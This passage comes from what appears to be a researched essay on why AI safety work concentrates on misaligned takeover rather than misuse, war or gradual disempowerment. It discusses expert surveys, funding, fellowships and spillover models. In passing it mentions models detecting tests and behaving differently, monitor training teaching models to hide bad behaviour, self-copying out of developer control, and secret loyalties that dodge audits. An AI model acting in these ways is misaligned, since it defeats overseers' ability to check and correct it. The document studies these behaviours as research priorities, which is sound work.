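The specialists rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to rank the areas. The top five areas and the three highest-ranked multi-agent areas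 are below.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
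| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and tests | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6–7 |
| 11 | Safety and unexpected behaviour in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7 |

Some of these results support the tractability explanation. Practical tests and monitoring ranked well, including tests for deception, which are directly relevant to takeover. Theoretical areas ranked near the bottom.

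The multi-agent results count against the tractability explanation. Only two categories had every area ranked in the top 30: multi-agent safety and tests in specific domains such as hacking. Multi-agent metrics scored 4.14 for tractability, slightly more than the 4.00 for validating and applying interpretability methods. Yet the main machine-learning conferences accepted almost 15 times as many papers on interpretability as on multi-agent safety. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders pay for multi-agent test environments within the next two years.

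There is a similar mismatch for misuse. Tests of whether models can help with weapons came second in the specialists' ratings, but dangerous-capability evaluations of all kinds make up only about 2% of the conference safety papers. The staff figures are closer to the ratings: about a sixth of the technical staff in McAleese's count work at organisations in the evaluations category.

O'Brien and colleagues also identified areas that specialists thought important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Their summary counts eight such areas, but their table lists nine. Most involve security, such as controlling access to a model, protecting its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and checking the software used to build it. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes, so the low scores may reflect the budget more than the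 value of the work.

Several of the difficult areas are central to misaligned takeover, including working out how language models reason, getting a model to reveal what it knows, and stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's control. Preventing self-copying scored only 2.75 for tractability. If researchers chose areas only by tractability, they would avoid some of the main problems of takeover. Detecting modified models or poisoned training data scored 3.00. This is probably the area on the list closest to finding a secret loyalty, so the audits that 80,000 Hours recommends may be harder than they look.

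The ranking is fragile because so few people rated each area. If one of the seven specialists who rated the importance of multi-agent metrics had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have ranked 14th instead of 7th. People may also be optimistic about fields they know well, though that would affect other areas too.

Agreement with a statement also doesn't measure how much progress the money would buy. A specialist could strongly agree that $10 million would help in each of two areas and still expect ten times as much progress in one as in the other. The survey therefore can't rule out differences in tractability large enough to explain the current division of effort. Like Saeri and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold for harm far below an existential catastrophe.

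O'Brien and colleagues left governance and broader social research off the list, so nobody rated arms control, tax policy or ways of measuring human influence. This is the biggest limitation for comparing scenarios. The results are evidence that multi-agent research is more tractable than its small share of papers suggests, but they provide no direct evidence about most remedies for gradual disempowerment or war.

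### Whether few solutions means few attempts

A problem can look intractable because hardly anyone has worked on it. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. The term "gradual disempowerment" dates only from that year.

When few people have worked on a problem, the lack of a solution is only weak evidence that it is hopeless. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be solvable or hopeless, and that if it is solvable, each researcher-year has a 1% chance of producing a workable plan. After 20 researcher-years without a plan, the chance that the problem is solvable has fallen only from 50% to 45%. After 300, it would be about 5%. Work specifically on gradual disempowerment probably totals closer to 20 researcher-years than 300, so the lack of a plan should only slightly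 reduce confidence that the problem can be solved.

Takeover also offered few experiments until AI models became capable enough to deceive the people testing them. A similar change is under way in multi-agent research. AI agents now write code together, trade, and deal with other people's agents on the web, so researchers can observe interactions that they once had to simulate. Researchers can also test and improve the shared protocols that developers have built for communication and payment between agents, and the identity credentials that help trace an action to the agent responsible.

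Researchers know how to train simpler systems to cooperate more reliably but have not yet extended those methods to the most capable models. Failures involving many agents often appear unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Some research on AI's effects on society has also become practical. In an online forum for ChatGPT users, for example, discussion of emotional dependence on AI rose sharply nearly six months before major news outlets reported the problem. Researchers can use cases like this to test warning signs without waiting decades. Defences against misuse can also work outside the AI model, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing software flaws faster.

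Most of this work addresses attacks, accidents and harm to users, which are quite different from a permanent loss of human influence. Some proposals address that loss more directly, such as reputation systems and new kinds of contract for AI agents. Researchers can test these on a small scale, but it is unclear whether real institutions would adopt them quickly enough.

### Whether easier research prevents more harm

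Measurable progress in research does not always reduce risk. Shah and colleagues write that red teams can measure how hard it is to get a dangerous ability out of a model, but that researchers don't yet understand well how that difficulty relates to overall risk. They also warn that training a model to satisfy a monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour. The model would then look safer because the monitor reported fewer problems.

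Some models can now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so the quick feedback that makes takeover attractive to study can be wrong. Researchers can run more experiments to check for this, while most theories about war can't be tested by experiment, but good test results are still weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Successful research can also have side effects. One specialist surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build more capable AI.

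Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that working on a well-understood problem can increase the danger. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system's release until it is solved. If they overlook or don't understand a problem, it is illegible, and they may allow the release anyway. Solving a legible problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai therefore thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

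For example, a company might refuse to release a system until it had solved problem A, but ignore problem B. Say B carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each year of work before the release removes one percentage point. Solving A a year early would leave the risk from B one point higher, with no benefit from solving A because the company would have waited anyway. If the company would have released the system with A unsolved, and A carried a 5% risk, solving it would remove five points. On these numbers, work on A does more harm than good only if the chance that the company would have waited is above about 83%.

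Several readers of the post doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Some companies have also released image generators that make fake nude pictures of real people, although ways to prevent this exist. Dai replied that the argument would still apply to whatever problems do delay a release. That is logically sound, but the argument then applies to much less safety research.

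Another objection, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that researchers may have to solve legible problems first. Learning to align current models, for example, may give them knowledge and skills for aligning systems whose work people can't check. Dai responds by asking whether some less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on. One reader feared that this advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems towards obscure ones that others had neglected for good reason.

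The distinction also suggests a different reason why some scenarios get little work. Dai expects problems that policymakers don't understand to be unclear to researchers and funders too. Researchers and funders might then neglect a scenario before anyone has found out whether it is tractable. Gradual disempowerment may be an example, but Dai's readers disagreed with each other about it. One considered it illegible, while another said that some people find it obvious and others think it would not matter once alignment was solved.

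If Dai is right, an index of human influence could be useful long before anyone had shown that it predicts a catastrophe, because leaders who saw it fall might be convinced that there is a problem. But such problems may be hard to explain. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists the concentration of resources and power after AGI among many problems Dai has tried to make clearer to others. Dai doubts that even the greatest plausible effort would get all of them across to the people who need to understand them.

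## Explanation by leverage: work on misalignment may reduce the other risks

Researchers may also concentrate on misaligned takeover because preventing it would help with the other scenarios. A takeover might happen soon after AI becomes capable enough, and nobody could undo it. If developers build AI that reliably does what its users want, those users can use it to reduce the remaining risks. It could design vaccines, check whether a rival state is keeping a treaty, or warn people that they are losing influence over their government. A year of work on misalignment would then reduce several risks, unlike work on arms control, which mostly reduces one.

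The generous mapping of papers to scenarios does not fully capture this benefit, because it counted each paper at most once in total across all scenarios. If the leverage explanation is right, an interpretability paper could count fully towards takeover and also partly towards misuse.

### How much spillover would be enough

Let s be the spillover from misalignment research to misuse, as a fraction of what direct work on misuse would achieve. If s is 0.5, a year of work on misalignment reduces misuse half as much as a year of work on misuse itself. Suppose returns are exponential and both scenarios have the same tractability, a. If T is the residual risk of takeover and M is the residual risk of misuse, then one more unit of effort removes

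a(T + sM) if it goes to misalignment, and aM if it goes to misuse.

Misalignment is the better choice as long as T + sM is greater than M, which means

T > (1 − s)M.

With no spillover, work on misuse should start when the two risks are equal. If s is 0.5, it should start when takeover is half as likely as misuse. If s is −0.25, work on misalignment makes misuse somewhat worse, so work on misuse should start while takeover is still 1.25 times as likely as misuse.

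The difference in effort can be large. Suppose takeover starts at 20% and misuse at 10%.

| Spillover (s) | Effort on misalignment before work on misuse should start | Takeover risk by then | Misuse risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 units | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0.69 units | 10% | 10% |
| −0.25 | 0.38 units | 13.7% | 11% |

A spillover of one half quadruples the work that should go to misalignment before any goes elsewhere. Smaller spillovers can matter as much if they affect several scenarios. Using only the 2020 survey's scaled means for takeover, misuse and war, an s of 0.25 for both misuse and war raises the effort that should go only to takeover from about 1.2 units to about 2.6. An s of −0.25 for both lowers it to about 0.7.

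Work on other scenarios can also reduce the risk of takeover. For example, better computer security keeps a model away from terrorists, and it also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. If work on misuse reduces takeover at a fraction t of the direct rate, the condition becomes

(1 − t)T > (1 − s)M.

When s and t are equal, they cancel out, and work on misuse should again start when the two risks are equal. So for this explanation to hold, alignment research has to help with other scenarios more than work on those scenarios helps with takeover.

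### Whether takeover comes first

Preventing takeover isn't more valuable just because takeover would come earlier. Suppose takeover has a 20% chance of happening in the next decade and, if it doesn't happen, gradual disempowerment has a 20% chance afterwards. The chance of avoiding both is 80% × 80%, or 64%. Removing either risk would raise that chance to 80%.

Tom Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that there is a reason to postpone most work on gradual disempowerment. He expects it to happen slowly enough for people to study it as it develops, with help from much better AI. In contrast, he argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup is visibly under way, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will resist any attempt.

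This reasoning doesn't apply to every scenario. Helping someone make a pathogen requires less capable AI than overpowering humanity does, so a misuse catastrophe could easily come before a takeover, and so could a war. Gradual disempowerment may already have partly begun. In a reply to Davidson, one of Kulveit's co-authors on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper describes the AI arms race as an early example.

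Waiting is also risky if people can no longer see what is happening. 80,000 Hours worries that AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them, and that only people with the best systems will be able to keep up with rapid change. If that happened early, most people might not notice the later stages.

### Whether people with aligned AI would keep control

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that well-aligned AI would probably prevent gradual disempowerment. Greenblatt expects that at least some powerful people would ask their AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or government would lead. If the answer was that all humans would lose control, they would choose something else. Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power, so this does not require public spirit or a treaty.

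Davidson reaches a similar conclusion. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest on their behalf. Governments could tax what AI systems earned. Davidson guesses that total human disempowerment despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

In a response to Davidson, Kulveit objects that companies and states will deploy much of the AI and will align it with the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how it is spent. Ownership could become just as nominal, since property rights depend on a state to enforce them. One reader replied that English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a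 violent takeover than gradual disempowerment. That weakens the analogy, although later monarchs peacefully gave up the power they had left.

Greenblatt thinks much of the disagreement is about whether keeping humans in charge is a one-time disadvantage or a permanent one. One of the paper's authors imagined two competing groups that each ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible, with the second group adding the condition that its human members stay in charge. The author expected the first group to win. Greenblatt thought the second group might fall behind once and then keep pace.

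A group that gives up 10% of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rivals stays at 90% of their size, but one that falls a further 5% behind each year is at 60% after ten years and 8% after fifty. Having humans approve decisions seems likely to be an ongoing disadvantage, because rivals that skip this step can act faster every time. Letting an aligned AI decide on people's behalf might be much less of a disadvantage, but a small flaw in its alignment would then matter more.

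Advice helps only if it is truthful and people listen to it. Davidson tried arguing that AI advice would not help and found the case more convincing than expected. Companies might sell AI that flatters its customers, and governments might prefer AI that justifies their policies, so that nobody gets a warning. But AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and Davidson thinks that honesty might well carry over to other questions. One of Kulveit's co-authors asked why political leaders so often listen to bad advisers today. Davidson conceded that AI advisers might not give enough warning of a future much worse than it could have been, but found it less plausible that they would fail to warn of one in which everyone died.

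The exchange makes a positive s for gradual disempowerment plausible, but its size depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses "aligned" to mean that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and thinks disempowerment could still happen with such AI. Kulveit accepts that the problem would go away if AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Current alignment training is much closer to the weaker standard.

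A rise in one risk may also offset part of the fall in another. In the same discussion, a co-author pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Davidson answered that such rules would concentrate wealth among the humans who could invest, rather than give it to AI systems. But if aligned AI keeps a few owners and officials in power while everyone else loses influence, the result is extreme power concentration. If work on misalignment lowered the probability of gradual disempowerment by 10 percentage points but raised the probability of power concentration by 6, the total risk would fall by only 4 points.

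### Failures among many systems

Critch (2021) had made a similar objection several years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes processes that continue regardless of who carries out each step. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

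In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin trading with one another faster than regulators can follow. Their products are so cheap that it is hard to show in court that the companies harm anyone. By the time people realise that the companies are not serving human interests, society depends on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Competition leads to the same result whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough to prevent this.

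In another of the stories, two countries build automated systems to detect attacks and retaliate, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. More reliable AI would make the malfunction less likely, but each country would still threaten to destroy the other. Critch therefore recommends both making individual systems safer and reducing the competition and distrust between the people who use them.

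Christiano thought the story about companies described ordinary misalignment. He reasoned that an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would tell the board what was happening and try to reach an agreement with other companies. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy added that people with aligned AI could ask it to design better ways for AI systems to cooperate.

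Critch replied that the board might tell the AI to stop consulting it, because board meetings made the company too slow. The AI might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board would go ahead anyway because its competitors were doing the same. All the boards would prefer to slow down together but would fail to agree on how. Critch accepted that the AI in this story is imperfectly aligned, so better alignment would help. But the story also shows why companies might not use the best alignment available.

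Critch's advice to researchers also depends on what others will do anyway. Large technology companies already want their AI to do what they ask, so one more alignment researcher may mostly speed up work that the companies would have paid for. They have less reason to work out how competing companies' AI systems could reach fair agreements. This argument is good for work on training models to follow instructions, but weaker for research on hidden goals, because a model with hidden goals may still sell well.

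However, Critch's own ratings don't greatly favour multi-agent research. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored research areas out of 10 for how much they help, and called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, which teaches AI what people want, got 1, and multi-agent reinforcement learning got 2. Research on limiting the side effects of an AI's actions got 4, although it concerns a single system with a single user.

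### How alignment could make other risks worse

An autocrat who wants to use AI to seize power needs AI that follows orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without alignment, because nobody could get the system to carry out a complicated plan reliably. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that people may hesitate to attempt a power grab with AI they don't trust, in case it turns on them. Better alignment would remove that fear. Work on alignment could therefore increase the risks of misuse and AI-enabled human takeover.

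Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare several kinds of safety work. Their conclusions, in simplified form, are below.

| Work | Likely effect on misuse, including human takeover |
|---|---|
| Training a model on human or AI feedback | Mixed: the model learns to refuse harmful requests, but also to be more useful |
| Changing a model's internal representations | Worse if the wrong people have access to the model's internals |
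| Corrigibility (making AI accept correction) | Worse, because whoever controls the AI can give it new goals |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | Better, because users find it harder to trick the model |
| Rules that slow competition or require outside risk assessments | Better |

Any user can try to trick a model, but only people with access to its internals can change its representations. They include its developers, anyone who steals the model, and everyone if the developer publishes the weights. Small amounts of further training can also undo a model's refusals. The developers of constitutional AI, which trains models on feedback from another AI, acknowledged that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

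An AI aligned with everyone's interests would in principle refuse to help one group dominate the rest, and a very capable AI that tried to resist misuse might usually succeed. But companies have a commercial reason to sell assistants that do what the customer asks, and someone could later use the techniques that gave an AI good goals to replace those goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative.

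Alignment research might also increase other risks by making AI ready for use sooner. Critch expected research on how models handle unfamiliar situations mostly to speed up deployment, without making models much more reliable when they are deployed, and rated the area only 1 out of 10. Earlier deployment gives governments less time to prepare for misuse or negotiate with rivals, and it means human workers are replaced sooner. This effect is smaller if companies would release unsafe systems anyway, because better alignment would then change the release date less.

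### Measures that address several scenarios

Some measures should reduce the risk of takeover without helping an autocrat. 80,000 Hours thinks alignment audits would make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. But in the first tests, audits of a model's behaviour detected almost nothing unless the auditors knew whom the model secretly served (Lamerton and Roger, 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). Checking the training data worked better, but a company executive planning a takeover could control that data, so outside auditors would need a legal right to see it.

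Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are most hopeful about governance. Less competition between companies or states would give developers more time to make AI safe and regulators more time to prevent misuse. Liability for harm, independent tests before release and checks on customers' identities could also reduce both risks. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it helps independent safety researchers and spreads power but also gives more people the chance to misuse the model.

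A measure like this can reduce total risk more than specialised work does, even if it is not very effective against any one scenario. If five scenarios are equally likely and a measure reduces each a quarter as much as direct work would, it removes 1.25 times as much total risk as direct work on one scenario. The leverage argument can therefore be a reason to prioritise governance over misalignment research.

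Preventing human takeover also affects the other scenarios. 80,000 Hours notes that a single dominant AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to cut corners on safety. Concentrating all power in one country would end the danger of great-power war, and terrorists would find it harder to misuse dangerous AI if only one group had access to it. But the race for such power could make everyone more reckless. 80,000 Hours can't tell whether power concentration would make the other AI risks better or worse overall.

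### What is known about the size of the spillover

Nobody appears to have measured s for any pair of scenarios. The evidence below concerns the spillover from work on misaligned takeover.

| Other scenario | Likely sign of s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Depends on the technique | Experiments on jailbreaks and on undoing refusals, but none on catastrophic misuse itself |
| AI-enabled human takeover | Positive for audits, possibly negative for obedience | Early audit tests; otherwise argument |
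| Gradual loss of control | Probably positive | Argument |
| AI-exacerbated war | Unknown | Argument |

Misuse has the most evidence, but that evidence doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies in which people with a language model did not produce significantly better plans for a biological attack than people with only the internet. They also cite 2025 evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer models were more useful for such tasks. The improvement could come from greater knowledge, better training to follow instructions, or both. To estimate s, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a particular alignment technique and see which version helped an attacker more.

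For gradual loss of control, s is probably higher in part 1 of *What failure looks like*, where the AI systems have the wrong goals, than in gradual disempowerment.

Work on misalignment could make war more or less likely. More reliable AI should cause fewer false alarms, and trusted AI advisers might help rival states negotiate. But reliable AI could also find a rival's submarines more easily. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* wondered whether AI diplomats would stop an arms race or compete to make commitments that ruled out a settlement.

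The leverage explanation therefore fits interpretability research better than alignment training. Interpretability can also help expose hidden loyalties, while much of alignment training makes AI more obedient to whoever controls it.

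## Explanation by path dependence: founders, funders, employers and training

Researchers may also concentrate on misaligned takeover because the people who started the field did. Newcomers learn from established researchers, funders support work they understand, and each year of research on a topic makes the next year's easier. If the field had begun with fears of an AI-assisted coup, it might look quite different today, even with the same evidence about every scenario.

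Path dependence is hard to separate from tractability. Interpretability is easier to study than it was ten years ago partly because many people have built tools for it. Someone choosing a topic today is right to use those tools, but the same effort spent on another topic might have made it just as approachable.

### The founding literature

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit his writing with bringing them into the field. In 2003 Nick Bostrom popularised a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The danger comes from one very capable system with the wrong goal, as in the "Superintelligence" scenario.

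*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a technical agenda. The 2016 paper listed five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from gaming their reward, supervising tasks that people find hard to check, exploring safely, and handling unfamiliar situations. All five concern how an AI system behaves, and the list leaves out users with bad intentions, arms races and states that no longer need their citizens.

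In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain how such ideas reach new people. They argue that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold together a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their opening example is a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows debates on the forums, and then takes a job building language models. The study describes how people join but does not measure which topics they would otherwise have chosen. The same channels can spread newer scenarios, as 80,000 Hours has done with extreme power concentration.

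The founders' main concern has lasted better than their methods. MIRI's early researchers mostly worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. That area now accounts for only about 1% of both the conference safety papers and the technical staff in McAleese's count. If habit and sunk effort alone kept the field in place, agent foundations should have been among the last areas to shrink. The early literature may have determined which problem researchers work on, but not the methods they use.

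Safety researchers also have little contact with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and the institutions that use AI. Some of its work is on topics close to gradual disempowerment. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 safety or ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. Just 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between them. But they classified papers by keyword, and about half of the authors with at least two papers had used both safety and ethics keywords, so the boundary is less sharp than the 83% suggests. Nobody knows whether more contact would have changed what safety researchers study.

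### The cost of changing direction

The best evidence on how readily scientists change topics comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for research on particular topics, scientists mostly applied if the topic was already close to their own work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the most similar 1% had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, and the amount of money offered mattered much less.

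An earlier version of the study found that getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers described a move of that size as "a qualitatively small difference".

Hill, Yin and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work tends to have. They call this the "pivot penalty", and it holds almost everywhere in science.

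An interpretability researcher who took up arms control would have little use for most of their skills, so the difficulty of switching fields could help explain why so few safety researchers work on war. It does not explain why so few audit models for secret loyalties, since an interpretability researcher could do that with nearly the same tools.

Switching topics is probably easier in AI safety than in medicine, because many safety researchers are early in their careers, their experiments take weeks, and the same programming skills serve several topics. Even if switching were hard, that would not justify the present division of research effort. Myers found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them are more productive. A funder who wanted more work on a neglected scenario might get good value, but would probably have to pay for researchers'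 time to retrain.

### Fellowships and their mentors

Much of the field's training happens in fellowships. The largest in this literature is MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months. MATS reports that it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021 and that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. It also led 48 of the conference safety papers, more than any other organisation, although this count includes papers that mention MATS only in the acknowledgements.

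Mentors shape what fellows study, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' review of the winter 2023–24 programme. The organisers chose the mentors first, then selected fellows to fit each mentor's requirements. The number of fellows they could take depended on funding, which depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. Of the 63 fellows, 10 worked with one interpretability researcher, Neel Nanda, and 52% of the final presentations involved interpretability.

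If a scenario has few established researchers, few people can mentor fellows to work on it, and few of those fellows can become mentors later. The number of people working on it can therefore stay small. Mentors also help fellows find jobs. Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 survey by MATS, 21 named a mentor's reference as one way the programme had helped them, and 24 named professional connections. The respondents were self-selected and probably more successful than average.

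Rocket and colleagues, the organisers, worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research might steer the whole field, which they estimated at about 500 technical researchers. They planned to make interpretability less dominant and to support mentors in governance. MATS has since had tracks for policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, systems security, and biosecurity. None of its seven tracks is specifically about war or gradual disempowerment, though a policy or strategy project could cover either.

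Selection still favours people who can run experiments on models. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026. For the empirical track, MATS based 35% of each applicant's score on technical ability, and half of that 35% on machine-learning engineering. These criteria suit the projects on offer, but applicants whose expertise is in other fields, such as the history of arms races, would score badly.

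Fellowships do not necessarily take people away from work on other scenarios. In the winter 2023–24 programme, 24% of fellows said they would otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they would have taken a technology job unrelated to alignment. The fellowship therefore partly enlarges the field, adding people who do what the mentors already did.

### One dominant funder

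Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder in the conference papers. Researchers credited it in 120 safety papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which came next, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, its own main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

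The field briefly had another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the fund expanded the community in 2022 before FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

With so few donors, a handful of grantmakers can decide whether a small topic survives. Researchers who need a grant may also avoid scenarios they expect those grantmakers to find unconvincing. In 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration. It was worth about 2% of what Coefficient Giving has given since January 2024.

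But Coefficient Giving's direct reach is smaller than its lead over other donors suggests. The 120 papers are about 5% of conference safety papers, and about a fifth of those with a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder. Some of its influence is indirect. Transformer notes that training programmes such as MATS depend on a small circle of like-minded donors, and a fellow's paper may thank only the programme. Even so, most people writing safety papers do not appear to depend on it.

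A single large funder could also correct an imbalance more easily than many small ones, because it can see most of the field and pay for whatever is missing. So its dominance explains the concentration only if its grantmakers favour work on takeover or overlook what others neglect. The acknowledgements cannot show which applications the grantmakers rejected.

### AI companies as employers

In early 2026, a safety researcher estimated in a blog post that Anthropic employed a clear majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, up from less than half in 2024. The estimate was one person's judgement, written quickly and without a headcount. The post also claimed that the field barely exists independently of Anthropic, which a reader called an exaggeration because many other organisations work on safety. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. If that were the true number,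 each would need to be weighted as more than 14 people elsewhere for Anthropic to have a majority. The count is probably too low, but the estimate still depends heavily on how one weights skill.

Companies look less dominant in the conference papers. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of them, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which together is at most 10% of the total. The companies' influence may be greater, because other researchers read their papers, use their models and hope to work for them. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme thought 41% of the fellows they assessed could get an offer from a company safety team, while 16% could found a new safety organisation. Fellows who want to join a company team have a reason to learn what those teams do.

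*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. Company papers increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, mainly alignment and testing. Multi-agent safety and policy were consistently low priorities.

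Strauss and colleagues were mostly interested in what happens after release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk uses or effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. If employers were the main reason for the gap, universities should have filled more of it. Most of these subjects are only loosely related to the catastrophe scenarios, although persuasion matters to gradual loss of control if AI systems influence what voters want. Strauss and colleagues found just 6 company papers and 16 university papers on persuasion and similar effects on behaviour.

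They blame the pattern on commercial incentives and on "x-risk" ideology, a focus on existential risk that began with writers such as Bostrom and spread from companies to universities. They give examples of both but test neither. Universities did pay much more attention to bias and ethics than companies did, which fits the idea that a company's interests and culture affect its research but does not show which of the two matters more.

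Companies have a reason to avoid research that could make them look bad, such as work on how their own executives might secretly make a model loyal to themselves. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they expected these reviewers to block. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests a reason for the shortage of loyalty audits beyond tractability and switching costs.

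Managers may have less control than this implies. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything" because researchers work on what they want. Both accounts could be true if researchers choose their own projects but learn which ones they can publish.

Research fashions at companies can also spread. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out a model's internal computations. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had drawn some university language researchers into the area. But interpretability research may also have grown because people thought it would work.

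### How much the field has changed

Many of the field's topics have changed fast, which would be surprising if early choices had locked it in. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest area of conference safety research in 2023, and dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and research on deception have all grown from almost nothing.

Researchers have also dropped methods that disappointed them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested in sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into separate, understandable features. In a 2025 report listed by Arb Research, the team announced poor results on practical tasks and gave the method a lower priority. Transformer later reported that the company was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

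According to McAleese's figures, the share of the field working on governance and other non-technical questions rose from about a quarter in 2022 to 45% in 2025. McAleese changed the method between the two counts, so the true shift may be smaller.

Most of these changes were in how people study takeover and misuse, the two scenarios that evaluations, monitoring and deception research mainly address. The growth of governance work may be the main exception, but nobody has counted how much of it concerns war or gradual loss of control. So the field's history is weak evidence that old methods constrain researchers, and better evidence that its original choice of problems does.

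A simple model shows how long an early imbalance could last in a growing field. Suppose 90% of researchers start out working on takeover. A fraction m of newcomers take their mentors' topics, in the same proportions as the existing field, while the rest split evenly between takeover and everything else. Nobody changes topic later. When the field has grown by a factor of G, takeover's share is

50% + 40% × G^−(1−m).

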